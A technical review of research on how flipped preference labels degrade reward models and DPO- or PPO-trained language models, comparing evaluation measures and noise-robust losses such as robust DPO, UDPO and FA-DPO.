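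Gemma's result is harder to explain, since the formula predicts halving at 25% or earlier. Wu took no measurements between 30% and 50%, so the exact figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The formula also describes the best possible fit, which one epoch of training may not reach. The optimisers commonly used for language models rescale small gradients, so the margins may not shrink in proportion to the signal in the labels.

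The drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings change. With 10% of preferences flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently than it did without the flips, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong, and about 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% flipped, the figures were about 12.5% and 8%. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, even with identical labels.

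Flipped labels made DeBERTa less confident. The share of test pairs that it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero at 50% flips, while the share that it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not grow. Shen and colleagues saw the same loss of confidence in all their models. The predicted probabilities gathered around 50% as noise increased, and they did so faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF already contained more noise.

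Wu's models also favoured long responses more strongly as the noise increased. This is probably because length is easy to learn, so a model can still pick it up when the flips have obscured subtler signs of quality. Random flips cannot create the preference themselves, because they weaken every pattern in the labels, including any preference for length.

At 50% flips the labels contain no information, but DeBERTa still tended to rank responses by length. The ordinary correlation between score and length was 0.15, and the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, was 0.39. Wu overstates the rise in correlation, given as 0.16 to 0.39, by comparing an ordinary correlation with a rank correlation. The tendency to rank by length could appear even with an untrained scoring layer, because a pretrained network's internal features may vary with length.

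### Which measures reveal the damage

Unlike accuracy, some measures respond to the size of the margins, but whether they reveal the damage depends on the test labels.

In an example test set, labellers prefer A to B with 90% probability on every pair. A reward model trained on clean labels has a margin of 2.20, and one trained with 30% of labels flipped has a margin of 0.66. The table compares the two models on clean test labels and on test labels with 30% flipped.

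| Measure | Clean test: clean training | Clean test: noisy training | Noisy test: clean training | Noisy test: noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Average margin for the labelled response | 1.76 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Calibration gap | 0 points | 24 points | 24 points | 0 points |
| Average loss | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The model that learned from flipped labels has a worse calibration gap and average loss on clean test labels, but scores better on both measures when the test labels are noisy, because its 66% confidence matches the noisy labels exactly. Developers often hold out part of the training dataset for testing, so the training and test labels are likely to have the same error rate. In that case, good calibration shows only that the model has learned how often the labels agree with its choices.

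The ratio between the two models' average margins is the same in both tests, so the comparison works even with noisy test labels. But it requires a similar model trained on cleaner data. A small margin alone does not show that the labels were noisy, since the two responses may be close in quality.

Calibration can also mislead by improving when labels get noisier. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a model trained on UltraFeedback had a calibration error on RewardBench of 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The model was overconfident at first, so shrinking its margins brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. A well-calibrated model would have become underconfident, and its error would have risen. Even a model that answered 50% for every pair would have a calibration error of zero if the test included each pair in both orders.

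Statistical tests can detect smaller changes than a plain comparison of accuracies. Wu used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where exactly one of two models is right. It detected the effect of 10% flips in 64% of comparisons and the effect of 20% flips in all of them. A test based on five training runs per noise level detected an effect at every level.

Wu argues that accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, but McNemar's test uses the same right-or-wrong answers. A developer usually lacks a model trained on clean labels to compare with. Without one, an accuracy of 63% might come from flipped labels, a small network or a difficult dataset.

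A reward model's errors can also be measured by their size. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compares a standard Bradley–Terry model with its own seven-level model on RewardBench, without added noise. The standard model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, and the seven-level model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The paper treats the smaller errors as a sign of better calibration. However, the two losses can produce scores on different scales, so each model's errors should be judged relative to its margins on correctly ranked pairs. Flipped labels also shrink the margins of wrong rankings without making a reward model more reliable.

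Pan and colleagues measure the squared error of the reward model's scores, which detects shrinkage but requires a trusted rating for every response. The most direct check is to train a policy with the reward model and judge the policy's responses. This is expensive but can reveal large losses. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), one policy's win rate against its starting model fell from 63% to 44% when 40% of the preferences in the reward model's training data were flipped.

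### Noisy test labels, model size and training length

Wu's test labels came from HH-RLHF and probably include errors, which would make the true drops in accuracy larger than the measured ones. If 15–25% of the test labels are wrong at random, each measured drop is only 50–70% of the true one. The 4.5-point drop measured at 30% flips would then mean a true drop of 6.4 to 9 points.

The training labels contained errors too. Wu estimates that 10–15% were wrong before any were flipped, based on a 63% agreement rate between researchers and annotators. But if all the disagreement came from independent errors, researchers and annotators would each have erred on about 24% of pairs. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, DeBERTa's margin halved at a total error rate of about 30%, and Gemma's at about 40%.

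Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flipped preferences, because Gemma's margin shrank less than DeBERTa's. But the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. In addition, Shen and colleagues' largest base model lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, so these experiments cover only the low end of that range.

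Wu's models trained for only one epoch, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual flips. Longer training could do more harm, as it does in image classifiers, but the model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* memorised little over five epochs. When all of its training labels were random, its accuracy on those labels barely improved.

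## How much do flipped preferences degrade the trained language model?

Random flips usually do little harm to a language model at low rates and much more as the rate nears 50%. In recent experiments with DPO, flipping 20% of the preference labels lowered the model's win rate by up to 13 points, and flipping 40% mostly lowered it by 15 to 20 points. Most of the trained models still beat the ones they started from. Researchers have seen much larger declines when the flips followed a pattern, and when reinforcement learning optimised a policy against a flawed reward model.

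### Win rates from 0% to 50% noise

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how the performance of T5-Large changed as label noise increased. T5-Large is a language model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying as a helpful assistant (Anthropic-Helpful). The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled using a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the model on the labelled pairs with DPO, and used the gold model to compare the trained model with the starting model.

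They tried three kinds of noise. The first was random flips, and the second came from the erratic labeller described earlier, who errs mostly on pairs of similar quality. The third imitated a faulty reward model by adding a normally distributed error to each response's gold score and labelling the pair by the corrupted scores. Producing 20% noise on TL;DR this way required an error with a standard deviation of 1.55. With that error, a pair whose gold scores differ by 1 gets the wrong label 32% of the time, and a pair whose scores differ by 4 only 3% of the time.

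Each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts, but at 50%, training made the model worse. Labels with 50% noise carry no information, so they push the policy in random directions, and most random changes to a working model probably make it worse.

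*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) cites this study for the finding that ten points of extra noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. That applies only above 40% noise. At the error rates of roughly 15–25% that seem plausible for HH-RLHF, the same increase would lower the win rate by less than ten points.

The three kinds of noise did similar harm when they flipped the same share of preferences. This is surprising, because two of them mostly flip close pairs, where the wrong response is only slightly worse. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment only five to ten times, so they could have missed a modest difference.

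### Why the decline steepens

Random flips at rate ε multiply the signal in the labels by 1 − 2ε, but the chance variation in a finite dataset stays about the same size. Suppose a clean dataset favours the better kind of response by three standard deviations of this variation. After the flips, a model trained on the dataset learns the right preference with probability Φ(3(1 − 2ε)), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z.

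| Flip rate | Signal relative to chance variation | Probability of learning the right preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 99.2% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 96.4% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 88.5% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 72.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

The signal drops by the same amount at every step, but the probability of learning the right preference falls by less than one percentage point at the first step and by 23 at the last, because a strong signal can shrink a good deal before random variation starts to outweigh it. With four times as much data, the ratio would double, and the model would still learn the right preference 88.5% of the time with 40% of the preferences flipped. If the ratio started at 1, the probability would fall almost in a straight line, from 84% to 50%.

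In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a result of this form for DPO and for related methods that replace its logistic loss. They consider mislabelled data, in which each label flips with probability ε, and uncertain data, in which the labels come from an erratic labeller like the one Gao and colleagues simulated.

Their proof concerns a simplified task. The prompts form two clusters of equal size, and the correct reply is one token for the first cluster and another for the second. The proof treats each prompt's embedding, the list of numbers from which the model predicts its next token, as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Within each cluster, the points follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, and a parameter γ measures how tightly they gather around the centre. Training ends after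 a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

If the clusters are far enough apart and there are N training pairs, then with high probability the model ranks at most a share

c × exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

of new pairs wrongly, provided that

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N) ).

The flip rate appears only in the second formula, so the guaranteed error stays the same until the flip rate reaches a threshold, which moves towards 50% as the dataset grows. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions and γ = 1/4, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed to tolerate a flip rate of ε grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], which is the square law again. The theorem doesn't specify c or the constant hidden in O(·), so a developer can't use it to calculate the threshold for a particular dataset.

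Im and Li also prove that at ε = 0.5 the average error is exactly one half and its second derivative is zero, so the error curve is nearly straight near that point. Both results follow because training on reversed labels produces the reversed ranking, which makes the average errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add up to one. Their results for uncertain data are the same except for corrections of order 1/d.

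They tested these predictions on Llama-3.1-8B with datasets of statements about an AI model's attitudes. For willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), the embeddings of the two kinds of statement were about 18 units apart, and accuracy held up to fairly high flip rates. For a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was about 5 units, and accuracy began to fall almost linearly at low flip rates. The distance also depends on the model. On the second dataset, it was 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which tolerated noise best, and 3.3 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which tolerated it worst.

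The theorem fits the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, but it covers ranking two one-token replies, a far simpler task than writing a summary. It also holds only for a limited number of training steps, which excludes the later phase in which a model memorises individual flips.

### Plain DPO on newer models

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reports tests of ordinary DPO on two more recent models. Its HH task uses the helpfulness conversations from Anthropic's data. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

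| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of the preferences lowered the win rate by 7 points on average, and going from 20% to 40% lowered it by another 10. At 40%, all four models still beat their starting points, but they had lost much of their gains from DPO. The Llama model kept just over half of its lead above a 50% win rate on HH, and the Qwen model kept about a fifth of its lead on TL;DR.

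Both datasets contained errors before the researchers flipped any labels. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, the three columns correspond to total noise of about 20%, 32% and 44%. The win rates above 50% in the last column would then agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that training still helps at 45% noise. The first column also understates what DPO could achieve with clean labels, so noise does more damage than the table shows.

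Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, ran a similar test with Llama-3.2-3B. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 compared the DPO-trained model's responses with the supervised fine-tuning targets. In this table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
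| TL;DR Summary | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

Chance alone could move each figure by two or three points, enough to explain the drop from 71.0% to 69.5%. The rise to 76.0% is harder to explain. At 40% flips, the paper reports 61% wins, 30% ties and 9% losses on Anthropic-Harmless, while the cleaner settings had 12–13% ties and 23–24% losses. If the paper has swapped ties and losses at 40% flips, the correct figure would be 65.5%, in line with the other tasks.

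Performance on summarisation fell most, by 22 points. Zhang and colleagues name only one preference dataset for training these policies, HH-RLHF, so summarisation may have been an unfamiliar task. That would match the reward model results, where flips sometimes did more damage outside the training distribution.

Both papers also test modified training methods, most of which lost less than plain DPO at 40% flips.

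### A policy can rank well and write badly

A DPO-trained policy implicitly scores responses, so researchers can measure its ranking accuracy as well as its win rate. Xu and colleagues measured both for Pythia-1B, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They trained the model on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions.

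| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

The researchers used a small model to calculate each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 80%. Unlike random flips, these wrong labels followed a rule that the policy could learn.

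On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five points but cut the win rate from 87% to 34%, below the 50% that the starting model would score against itself. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in a pair, so a policy can rank most existing pairs correctly while becoming more likely to generate a response worse than both.

The flips may have had a larger effect because the chosen and rejected responses were so different. A policy that can easily tell the two apart soon fits most of the correct pairs. The flipped pairs then dominate training, as mislabelled images do in a classifier, and move the policy towards the rejected style. Xu and colleagues also attribute the collapse to overfitting, which they expect to be worse when the responses differ this much.

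The UltraFeedback results show the opposite mismatch. At 40% flips, the policy ranked pairs little better than chance, yet its win rate was 64%, only three points below the win rate without added flips. The rule used to choose the flips may have pushed the policy towards a trait that the judge happened to score highly. The 0% run also used a larger training set that still included the close pairs, which may explain part of the difference between the first two rows.

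Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for judging a model's responses. On the same dataset, two larger models had similar accuracy at 20% flips, 73.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 71.4% for Mistral-7B. When GPT-4o judged their responses, however, Llama's win rate was 62.9% and Mistral's was 45.8%. At 40% flips, the win rates fell to 56.1% and 35.4%.

### Selecting responses with a flawed reward model

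When developers use a separate reward model, its errors affect the policy through the responses it scores highly. Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to test this. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

Wu applied this test to the reward models trained on flipped HH-RLHF labels. The language model Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the reward model trained without added flips scored the selected responses. When that model also selected the responses, selection raised the score by 0.335. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this means a 58% chance that a labeller would prefer the selected response to an ordinary one. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at a 50% flip rate, selection was effectively no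 better than choosing at random.

Each reward model's own scores still rose with N, including those of the model trained on 50% flips. Even random scores would rise this way, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would mistake the rise for steady improvement.

The gain of 0.335 is probably too high, because the clean reward model scored the same outputs it had selected. An accuracy test would also have revealed the damage at 50% flips, but it gives less warning at lower flip rates.

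Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of s. If m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, the response with the highest score has

expected score = m√(1 + s²)

expected quality = m/√(1 + s²).

For N = 64, m is about 2.34.

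| Size of error (s) | Accuracy on random pairs | Apparent gain from best-of-64 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 65% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Doubling the error from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy by ten points, but removes more than a third of the true gain and increases the apparent gain. In a random pair, the error is as likely to favour the better response as the worse one. But the highest-scoring of 64 responses usually has a large error in its favour, and that error tends to grow with the number of responses. Flips also shrink a real reward model's scores, so its apparent gain may not grow with the flip rate as it does in this table.

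In this calculation the true gain never becomes negative, because the errors are independent of quality. Real reward models can have errors that raise the scores of bad responses, for instance if they score long responses too highly, and then harder selection can make the output worse.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* includes a test in which a reward model selects the best of 20 responses and GPT-5 compares it with the starting model's default output. With Llama-3.2-3B, flipping 40% of the reward model's training labels lowered the selected response's win rate from 80.0% to 69.7% on HH and from 79.4% to 69.1% on TL;DR. With Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rate fell from 81.3% to 63.3% on TL;DR and, as mentioned earlier, from 63% to 44% on HH. At 44%, the selected response lost more often than it won, but this does not prove that selection was worse than chance,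 because the default output may have been better than a typical sample.

Reinforcement learning can optimise a flawed score much further than picking from 20 or 64 responses, because it changes which responses the policy writes. Zhang and colleagues trained two policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One policy used a reward model trained without added flips, and the other used one trained with 30% of the labels flipped. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project supplied the gold scores.

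The gold score improved throughout training with the cleaner reward model but declined in the later stages with the noisy one, while the noisy model's policy drifted further from its starting point than the other policy did. Final win rates on Anthropic-Helpful were 74.3% with the cleaner model and 48.7% with the noisy one. This loss of almost 26 points is far larger than the 7.5 points that plain DPO lost on the same task when 40% of the preferences were flipped. The experiment compares only one policy of each kind, and the difference might have been smaller if training had stopped before the gold score fell.

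### Regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues found that raising β, the strength of the penalty that keeps a DPO policy close to its starting point, did not reduce the harm from noise and in some cases lowered the win rate further. A stronger penalty limits what the policy learns from correct pairs as well as from flipped ones. Increasing dropout, which slowed memorisation in image classifiers, lowered the win rate considerably.

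Removing doubtful pairs worked better for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model to calculate how clearly one response in each pair was better, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. This filter was based only on the size of the gap between the two responses, regardless of whether the label was correct.

Filtering the pairs at a threshold of 80% discarded more than half of them but consistently raised the win rate when the noise came from the erratic labeller or the faulty reward model. Both make most of their mistakes on close pairs. On the dialogue task with 20% noise, for example, the erratic labeller had less than a 7% chance of mislabelling any pair that passed the filter. The filter did not help against random flips, which are equally common among clear and close pairs, so it discarded data without lowering the noise rate. A threshold of 99% made results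 worse in every setting because too few pairs remained.

Developers don't have the gold reward model, so they would probably gain less from this filter in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that needs no outside judge. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss during training, and trained a new reward model on those. A policy optimised with the new model won 40.7% of its comparisons on helpfulness and lost 21.6%, while one optimised with a reward model trained on all the pairs won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. On harmlessness, the share of wins rose from 40.3% to 64.3%. Low-loss pairs are easier as well as cleaner, so removing wrong labels may account for only part of the improvement.

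## Can a different loss protect preference training?

A different loss can recover much of the performance that DPO loses when labels are flipped at random. In several experiments with 40% of the labels flipped, the better losses raised the win rate by ten points or more over plain DPO, but label smoothing, the simplest alternative, rarely helped. The gains are less reliable when the flips follow a pattern. Some recent methods also beat DPO without any added flips, so correcting the added errors cannot explain all of their advantage.

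### Conservative and robust DPO

The two oldest methods assume that a known share ε of the labels is reversed at random. If m is the policy's reward margin for a pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(m) for the given label and −log σ(−m) for the opposite label.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing to preference pairs by mixing the two losses:

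conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss applies the two-class correction of Natarajan and colleagues to preference pairs, so its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label.

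The gradients of the three losses differ only in one weight, which sets how hard a pair pushes the policy towards the response marked as chosen. If the weight is negative, the pair pushes the other way. DPO's weight is σ(−m), and the other two are

conservative weight = DPO weight − ε

robust weight = DPO weight + ε/(1 − 2ε).

For example, a pair with a margin of 0.85 has a DPO weight of 0.3. With ε = 0.2, its conservative weight is 0.1 and its robust weight is 0.63. The robust loss gives more weight to wrong labels as well as right ones, but most labels are right, so on average it moves the policy faster in the right direction.

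### Where each loss stops pushing

The conservative weight reaches zero at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training lowers the margin. This limits how confidently a policy can memorise any label, but it also further shrinks margins that flipped labels have already shrunk.

Suppose every labeller prefers response A, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. Plain DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, because 80% of the labels favour A. The conservative loss with ε = 0.2 lowers the target from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which reduces the best margin to 0.75. On average, this has the same effect as flipping 20% of the labels a second time. With 40% flips and ε = 0.4, the conservative loss reduces the best margin from 0.41 to 0.08, so the policy barely moves from its starting point.

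The robust weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 for ε = 0.2 and 2 for ε = 0.4, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows. With ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, −0.54 at a margin of 2 and −3.3 at a margin of 10. If the policy learns only patterns that many pairs share, conflicting labels limit how far the margins grow. But a policy that can tell individual pairs apart can raise the margin for every given label, including the wrong ones, so its training loss has no minimum. The backward correction for classifiers has the same weakness.

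Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for log-linear policies, in which only the last layer of the model learns. If the label-flip rate ε is known and the starting model's responses are varied enough, the gap in reward between the learned policy and the best one is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of weights and n the number of pairs. The proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights, so margins cannot grow indefinitely. For full neural networks, the error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data.

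### Tests of robust DPO

In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive completions of IMDb film reviews from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs in which one review scored clearly higher than the other, after flipping 40% of the labels. They also trained reward models with the same three losses, then used those models to train policies with PPO. The table shows the average reward at the end of training.

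| Loss and labels | Policy trained with DPO | Policy trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative loss, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust loss, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The spread of the rewards suggests that nearly all were close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.88 means that about one review in eight was negative. Robust DPO removed almost all of these negative reviews. Conservative DPO produced more of them than plain DPO, as expected if it shrinks the margins a second time, but the conservative loss helped when used to train a reward model for PPO. The reported spread is across reviews, not repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

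The experiment did not test the robust loss's main weakness. The DPO policies trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or 1.6 passes through the data, so they had little time to memorise individual labels.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding flips. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. With GPT-2-large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO, chose 0.1 based on accuracy on test pairs, and reused it for conservative DPO. That favours robust DPO, since the best ε may differ between the two losses.

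### Smoothing and flipping labels for reward models

Wang and colleagues had already used the conservative loss to train reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, this loss outperformed ordinary RLHF on noisy data. Wang and colleagues also tried flipping some labels and adding an adaptive margin to the loss.

Flipping a group of suspicious labels reduces errors only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 40% are wrong, flipping them all raises the group's error rate to 60%, so it would be better to drop the pairs or give them less weight.

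Later tests found little benefit from smoothing. In the best-of-20 test from *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate, averaged over both tasks and all three flip rates, was 75.5% with the ordinary loss and 75.7% with both the conservative and the robust loss. Qwen-3-1.7B's average was 63.9% with the ordinary loss, 65.0% with the conservative loss and 65.9% with the robust loss. On UltraFeedback, smoothing lowered the win rates of two 8-billion-parameter models by one to two points, while the robust loss lowered one model's win rate by five points and raised the other's by ten.

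Picking the best of 20 responses depends only on the order of the scores, so restoring the margins does not help. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulates a linear model with random flips. The robust loss undid the shrinkage of the learned weights but did not recover the information that the flips had destroyed. It cut the weights' relative error from 0.63 to 0.41, but the error in their direction, which determines the ranking, stayed at 0.38. With correct labels, that error would have been 0.15.

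### Losses that discount contradicted labels

A third way to use a known flip rate is to include it in the predicted probability of the label, as the forward correction does for classifiers:

flip-aware loss = −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss and reject it because its average differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. But two losses can have different averages and still lead to the same best policy, and Xu and colleagues prove that this one does if the flip rates are right. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reaches the same loss by a different route. Its version for policies, UDPO, is

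UDPO loss = −log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε),

which differs from the flip-aware loss only by a constant. The table compares the gradient weights for ε = 0.2.

| Margin for the label as given | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Flip-aware (UDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
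| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Under DPO, a label that contradicts the policy by two points affects the update 7.4 times as strongly as one that agrees with it by two points. The robust and flip-aware losses both reduce this ratio to 2.7. The robust loss does so by continuing to widen the margin on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, while the flip-aware loss makes only very small updates on pairs with a large margin in either direction. The flip-aware loss never falls below zero, so it avoids the robust loss's runaway margins. However, under the flip-aware loss, a correct label has almost no effect once the policy strongly prefers the wrong response.

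UDPO treats ε as a setting to tune. Its proof that overestimating ε does no harm assumes that every pair has one response that all careful labellers would prefer. Suppose instead that 60% of labellers prefer A, nobody makes mistakes, and the developer sets ε to 0.4. The loss is then lowest when the policy gives A a 100% probability of being preferred, because flipping 40% of unanimous labels would also produce a 60–40 split. The policy ranks the responses correctly but represents a slight preference as an overwhelming one.

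In tests with a GPT-5 judge and tuned settings for every method, UDPO had the highest average win rate apart from its own rescaled variant. Across two tasks and three flip rates, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 85.9% with UDPO, 85.3% with Dr. DPO, 84.7% with robust DPO, 71.4% with plain DPO and 70.7% with conservative DPO. On UltraFeedback without added flips, UDPO beat the best older method by about two points on each of two 8-billion-parameter models.

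Dr. DPO needs no flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace the average DPO loss with

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log[ average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ],

which multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. Suppose that the policy gives one label a probability of 90% and another 37%. At the default β′ = 1, the multipliers are about 1.4 and 0.6. At β′ = 0.1, they are 2.0 and almost zero. The name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the least favourable weighting of its data. Dr. DPO does the opposite and gives the most weight to the pairs that fit best.

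Over a whole dataset, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising generalized cross-entropy with q = 1/β′. At the default setting, this is the same as minimising absolute error, which explains why Dr. DPO can tolerate random flips without an estimate of their rate. SymPO, by Nishimori and colleagues, applies symmetric losses directly to preferences, so the same policy minimises the average loss with and without random flips.

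ROPO, a 2025 method, combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering. It gives each preference pair a weight of zero or more and limits how much of the data it keeps for training, so it can discard a suspicious pair but cannot reverse its label.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

Bukharin and colleagues (2024) add a separate correction to each pair's margin and penalize each correction in proportion to its size, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. If a label strongly contradicts the other data, a large correction for that pair can add less to the loss than changing the reward model to fit the label. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty leaves large corrections smaller than they should be, and the method's guarantees require the share of wrong labels to shrink as the dataset grows. In real datasets, that share does not fall just because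 developers collect more pairs.

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip probability for each pair. It replaces ε in the flip-aware loss with a logistic function of the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implied rewards. Training first fits this function using a partly trained policy, then alternates between updating the function and the policy. If the estimated flip probability exceeds 50%, the pair pushes the policy towards the response marked as rejected.

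With 40% of the labels flipped on HH_Golden, FA-DPO's win rate was 78.6%, compared with 54.1% for robust DPO, 49.2% for ROPO and 26.9% for plain DPO. On UltraFeedback it ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, while no other method exceeded 54.1%. But Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic function that FA-DPO fits. This gave FA-DPO a large advantage that it might not have with real labelling errors, even though they made the task harder by giving it only the length features. Without added flips, FA-DPO's win rate was within two points of plain DPO's on both datasets.

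The features also do not depend on the order of the two responses. FA-DPO can learn that labels are often wrong when the lengths differ greatly, but it cannot learn directly that they are wrong when the labeller chose the longer response.

*PLC-DPO* treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or uninformative. It standardises the policy's current margin for each pair, using a running mean and standard deviation over recent batches. A high result counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The loss is a weighted mixture of the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO because the margins mean little at first.

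Reliability-weighted DPO, or RW-DPO, replaces 1 − ε in the flip-aware loss with a separate weight w for each pair. A pair counts fully at w = 1, has no effect at w = 0.5 and counts in reverse at w = 0. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. The penalty stops growing once w is small, so w can fall all the way to 0. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares the method with others on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows each policy's win rate against a policy trained with plain DPO without added flips, averaged over three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

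| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
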